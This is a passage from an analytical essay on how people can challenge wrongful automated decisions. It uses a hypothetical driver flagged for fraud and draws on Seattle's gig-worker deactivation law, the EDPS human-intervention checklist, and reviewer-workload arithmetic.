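To limit anchoring, a reviewer could read Joyce's trip records, receipt and clinic letter and write down a provisional verdict before seeing the score of 86. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs that discourage people from accepting an AI's suggestion too quickly, including one that made them decide before seeing it. As a group, the designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but people disliked the ones that worked best. The task was choosing ingredients for meals, so the result may not carry over to fraud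 teams. Deciding first also takes more time per file.

How well independence, deadlines and binding results protect people depends on what happens if the organisation resists. When the American liver board misses its deadline, the patient's request succeeds automatically, but a European platform doesn't have to follow a default ruling against it.

Reopening similar cases can help far more people than individual appeals. In January 2026, New York City announced a settlement in which Uber Eats agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 delivery workers (Bhat, 2026, *Mamdani Secures a Multimillion-Dollar Settlement Over Delivery Worker Wage Theft*). The city had found that the company's automated rules cut workers off over cancelled orders even when the cancellations weren't their fault. These workers lost access between December 2023 and September 2024, so even those cut off last had waited about 16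 months.

An organisation could act sooner by setting a trigger in advance, such as five reversals for the same reason. In *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper similarly recommends that organisations respond to repeated successful appeals by fixing the cause as well as the individual cases.

### Two frameworks and their gaps

*Beyond Explanation* sorts the ways a challenge can fail into five types. In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which focuses on the reviewer and is meant for EU institutions to assess themselves.

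| Type of failure | How it could affect Joyce | Nearest item in the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The company gives no reason | Plain-language reasons, but for staff |
| Explanation without evidence | It mentions "suspicious trips" but won't show her which | None |
| Evidence without a forum | She has her records but nowhere to send them | Accessible appeals |
| Forum without standards | The reviewer can refuse for any reason | Decisions that staff can trace to their grounds |
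| Standards without remedies | The team agrees with her but leaves the account closed | None |

The paper is mainly about explanations given without evidence. It covers 168 legal disputes over algorithms, 120 of which had ended. People who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 finished cases (93%), while those who didn't succeeded in 1 of 11. Another count in the paper gives 13 finished cases without evidence, but the gap between the two groups stays about as large. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Four people received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost.

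The gap probably exaggerates the value of evidence, because lawyers tend to take cases they can prove. The paper acknowledges this and makes no causal claim. Its definitions may widen the gap further. A borderline case counted as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and plaintiffs who can do that are likely to have strong cases anyway. One researcher classified every case.

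The paper proposes a right to test the software. After an adverse decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of their data and see how the score changes. Joyce might learn that the repeated card payments raised her score the most, so she would know which trips to explain. She couldn't test the effect of the clinic letter, because the software has no field for it. People accused of fraud could run these tests only through a licensed representative, to make cheating harder.

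People most need to see the evidence against them when it is false. The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* describes focus groups with 16 Seattle drivers, many of whom had lost access over complaints that were, according to the study, fabricated, retaliatory or racially motivated. Uber replied that people control its evaluation process. But even when a person evaluates the complaint, a driver who never sees it can't show that it is false.

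The checklist is stronger on reviewers' working conditions, which the five types of failure leave out. It suggests a maximum workload per shift, a second independent reviewer for high-stakes decisions, planted errors to keep staff alert, and a way for staff to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Even if a company gave Joyce the evidence, clear standards and a remedy, the reviewer might still not have time to read her case.

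The two frameworks also rely on different people. The checklist relies on trained staff and recommends showing the software's output with a confidence score, which could strengthen anchoring. It also recommends occasionally testing staff without the software, but doesn't suggest hiding the score during a real review. *Beyond Explanation* would give the affected person the means to test the output, even if a human claims to have reached the same conclusion independently.

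None of the five failures is a correction that comes too late, and the checklist doesn't cover putting a decision on hold during an appeal or setting deadlines for answering one. Its only direct reference to appeals is that they should be accessible and user-friendly. It includes analysing the cause of a failure, but not reopening earlier cases affected by the same fault.

### Seattle's law on closed accounts

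Seattle has combined several of these features in a law on delivery apps. Since January 2025, companies have had to publish their rules for closing accounts, give notice before most closures, hand over the records behind the decision and allow workers 90 days to challenge it, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. Workers can sue once the company has replied, or 14 days after they submit the challenge.

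According to HKM Employment Attorneys' *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a lawsuit against DoorDash, the company must investigate fairly and show that the worker probably committed a violation. An employee with authority to reinstate the worker must certify the records. If the company withholds them, the law presumes that the company broke the law unless it has clear and convincing evidence to the contrary. This reverses the burden of proof that made the welfare systems so harmful to people who didn't respond.

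Workers normally get 14 days' notice, so they can object while they are still earning. The company can skip the notice for "egregious misconduct", which includes crimes. A worker might therefore lose their account at once if the software flags them for fraud, the kind of accusation Joyce faced.

The law is weaker on independence. Workers must first complain to the company that closed their account. Until 31 May 2027, the city can investigate whether the company followed the required steps, but not whether it had a permissible reason. If a company supplied every record and answered on time but kept the account closed for a bad reason, the worker would have to sue.

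Seattle's Office of Labor Standards reports in *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026) that 249 workers had asked about the law by early March 2026. Its staff had helped more than 30 workers get their accounts back and had made companies redo the process more than 20 times.

These numbers look small next to the number of account closures. The complaint alleges that DoorDash's reports to the city list thousands of closures of covered workers' accounts since the law took effect, and very few reinstatements. Nobody has published how many closures were wrongful, and the city's count would miss workers who got their accounts back without its help. The companies must send the city summary data every quarter, so the city could publish more complete figures.

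The plaintiff, Jason Slawson, says DoorDash rejected his appeal within minutes and that a person contacted him only after the city stepped in. DoorDash then allegedly told him that its records showed him driving at more than 300 miles per hour, and that he had been in Germany and falsified deliveries in Seattle. It restored his account after more than a month. If his version is accurate, the records contained either a data fault or signs of deception, and someone could have found out which by showing them to him at the start.

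In another case, Fair Work Center's *He Chose to Use Sick Time to Care for His Family* describes a DoorDash worker who waited almost a year to be reinstated, despite help from the group and a complaint to the city. Both accounts come from the workers' side.

Uber and Instacart tried to block the law, but a federal appeals court ruled for the city in March 2026. On 29 October the court replaced its reasoning on free speech with a narrower ruling that still favours the city (Morse, 2026, *9th Circ. Drops Speech Holding In Seattle Gig Worker Ruling*).

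An earlier Seattle scheme for ride-hailing drivers was more independent. It required just cause for closing an account and sent appeals to a panel with a neutral member both sides had accepted. According to *FareShare* (2025), which cites an earlier study with the drivers' union, 80% of drivers who qualified for representation had their closures overturned between July 2021 and December 2023. The figure leaves out drivers who didn't qualify or never asked, so it can't show how much the panel or the representation helped.

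Washington State also has an agreement with Uber that provides for outside dispute resolution if the two sides can't settle an appeal within 30 days. But Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* lists fraud among the grounds that drivers can't appeal. If an accusation of fraud is enough to trigger this exclusion, Joyce couldn't appeal.

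### Finding errors without waiting for complaints

Random audits can reach people who never appeal, but they need careful reviewers. In the earlier example of an agency that refused 10,000 applications, about 7% of the refusals that nobody appealed were wrongful. The agency's reviewers catch 80% of wrongful refusals but also object to 10% of correct ones. If they checked 100 unappealed refusals, they would object to about 15, roughly twice the true number of errors. If two reviewers checked each file and the agency counted only the refusals both objected to, it would count about 5, provided the reviewers made their mistakes independently.

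An organisation can also send risky categories of decision for review automatically, as Medicare Advantage does with refusals that insurers uphold on appeal. Joyce's company could send staff every closure involving a clinic or a driver with a long clean record. Someone has to identify the category first, as with a standing exception.

Another option is to require proof that the system works before anyone uses it. A small test can expose a bad system. At Joyce's company, 55% of closures are wrongful, so a careful check of five randomly chosen closures would have a 98% chance of finding at least one mistake. Proving that a system is good takes longer. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of closures are wrongful, the company would have to check about 60 and find no mistakes. A test also protects nobody if the organisation can ignore the result, as Ofqual did when it used its algorithm despite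 knowing that it often missed the exact grade.

The EDPS checklist says a system shouldn't go into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. Withdrawing one that is already running protects everybody from its mistakes, including people who would never complain, but the organisation still has to make the decisions another way. England's students got their teachers' grades instead, whose accuracy nobody had measured. If Joyce's company switched off its software, honest drivers would keep their accounts, but so would fraudsters unless staff found another way to catch them.

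### Should an institution approve the system first?

Ben Green, who reviewed 41 oversight policies, also proposed moving the burden from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using any algorithm for the decision. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would need evidence that people could do the job. It would then have to submit its case for public, democratic review and get approval before using the system.

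Even a well-trained reviewer can't refuse to run a flawed system, and may not be able to see its error rate. A body that had to approve systems before use could refuse, and its decision would protect people who would otherwise have to appeal one by one. If Australia had required such approval, officials would have had to defend income averaging before sending any debt notices.

Approval also has weaknesses. The body might trust whatever tests the agency chose to show it, and test results can go out of date. House prices near Chicago, for example, moved sharply after the assessor's model was trained on earlier sales. Green's proposal concerns government, so a private company like Joyce's would need a separate rule. Even a well-tested system will make some mistakes, which approval doesn't correct.

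### Does anyone have a right to a human decision?

Aziz Huq, an American law professor, argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that there is no good case for a general right to have a person make the decision. He considered four possible grounds for one: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harm to others. He found none of them sufficient. Human decisions can also be inaccurate and hard to explain, so replacing a machine with a person may replace one set of errors with another. He preferred a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would also address due process, privacy and discrimination.

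A score is calibrated if it matches what happens on average. Suppose 100 drivers have the same recorded week as Joyce, the software gives each an 86% chance of fraud, and 86 of them are fraudsters. The score is perfectly calibrated, but the software still closes the accounts of 14 honest drivers. Only facts outside the data can distinguish Joyce from the 86 fraudsters, and she has those facts.

This is a strong reason to let people submit evidence, but it doesn't show that a human must read that evidence. If software could verify a clinic letter as reliably as a person can, Joyce could get the mistake corrected without a human reviewer. Tests of automated reviewers have so far measured how often the software agrees with staff, which doesn't show that any software can verify evidence that reliably.

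The argument from dignity does require a human. On this view, someone accused of fraud is owed an answer from a person who can understand the accusation and take responsibility for it, even if software would be right slightly more often. The job applicants in Wang and colleagues' experiment seemed to want more than accuracy. Huq could reply that this preference doesn't amount to a right, and that an employee who signs whatever the software recommends isn't treating people with dignity.

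That reply is a good argument against token review, but it also shows that a useful right would have to let people put new facts to a person who can reverse the decision. Such a right would meet both objections to Huq's proposal and be narrower than the right he rejects. Software could still make the first decision and handle cases nobody disputes.

### The same 850 hours

Appeals, audits and repairs all draw on the same staff. Suppose the agency that wrongly refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applicants has 850 reviewer hours a year, and each file takes an hour. Suppose also that 2,000 of the refusals are of self-employed people, and a quarter of those are wrongful.

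| Use of the 850 hours | Wrongful refusals corrected that year | Correct refusals reversed by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every appeal | 320 | 45 |
| Reading refusals of self-employed people | 170 | 64 |
| Reading refusals at random | 68 | 77 |
| Repairing the model | 0 | 0 |

Appeals correct the most mistakes per review because 47% of the appealed refusals are wrongful. Reviewing a category of refusals would correct more only if more than 47% of them were wrongful. Michigan's unappealed fraud penalties would have met that condition, since the agency eventually reversed about 70% of them.

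Repairing the model looks worst in the table because it takes a year to show results. Suppose the repair uses all the hours in the first year, then halves wrongful refusals while staff go back to reading appeals. Over three years, 1,680 wrongful refusals would stand (1,000 + 340 + 340), compared with 2,040 if the agency had only read appeals. Over this period, the repair leaves fewer wrongful refusals standing than appeals alone if it removes more than about 24% of the errors.

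But 320 people whose appeals would have succeeded in the first year would get nothing, and an agency with a legal duty to hear appeals couldn't stop hearing them for a year anyway. It could instead set aside 200 hours for two reviewers to check 100 refusals that nobody appealed. Unless the agency paid for more staff, about 75 appeals that would have succeeded would go unread, but without the check it might not know which fault to repair.
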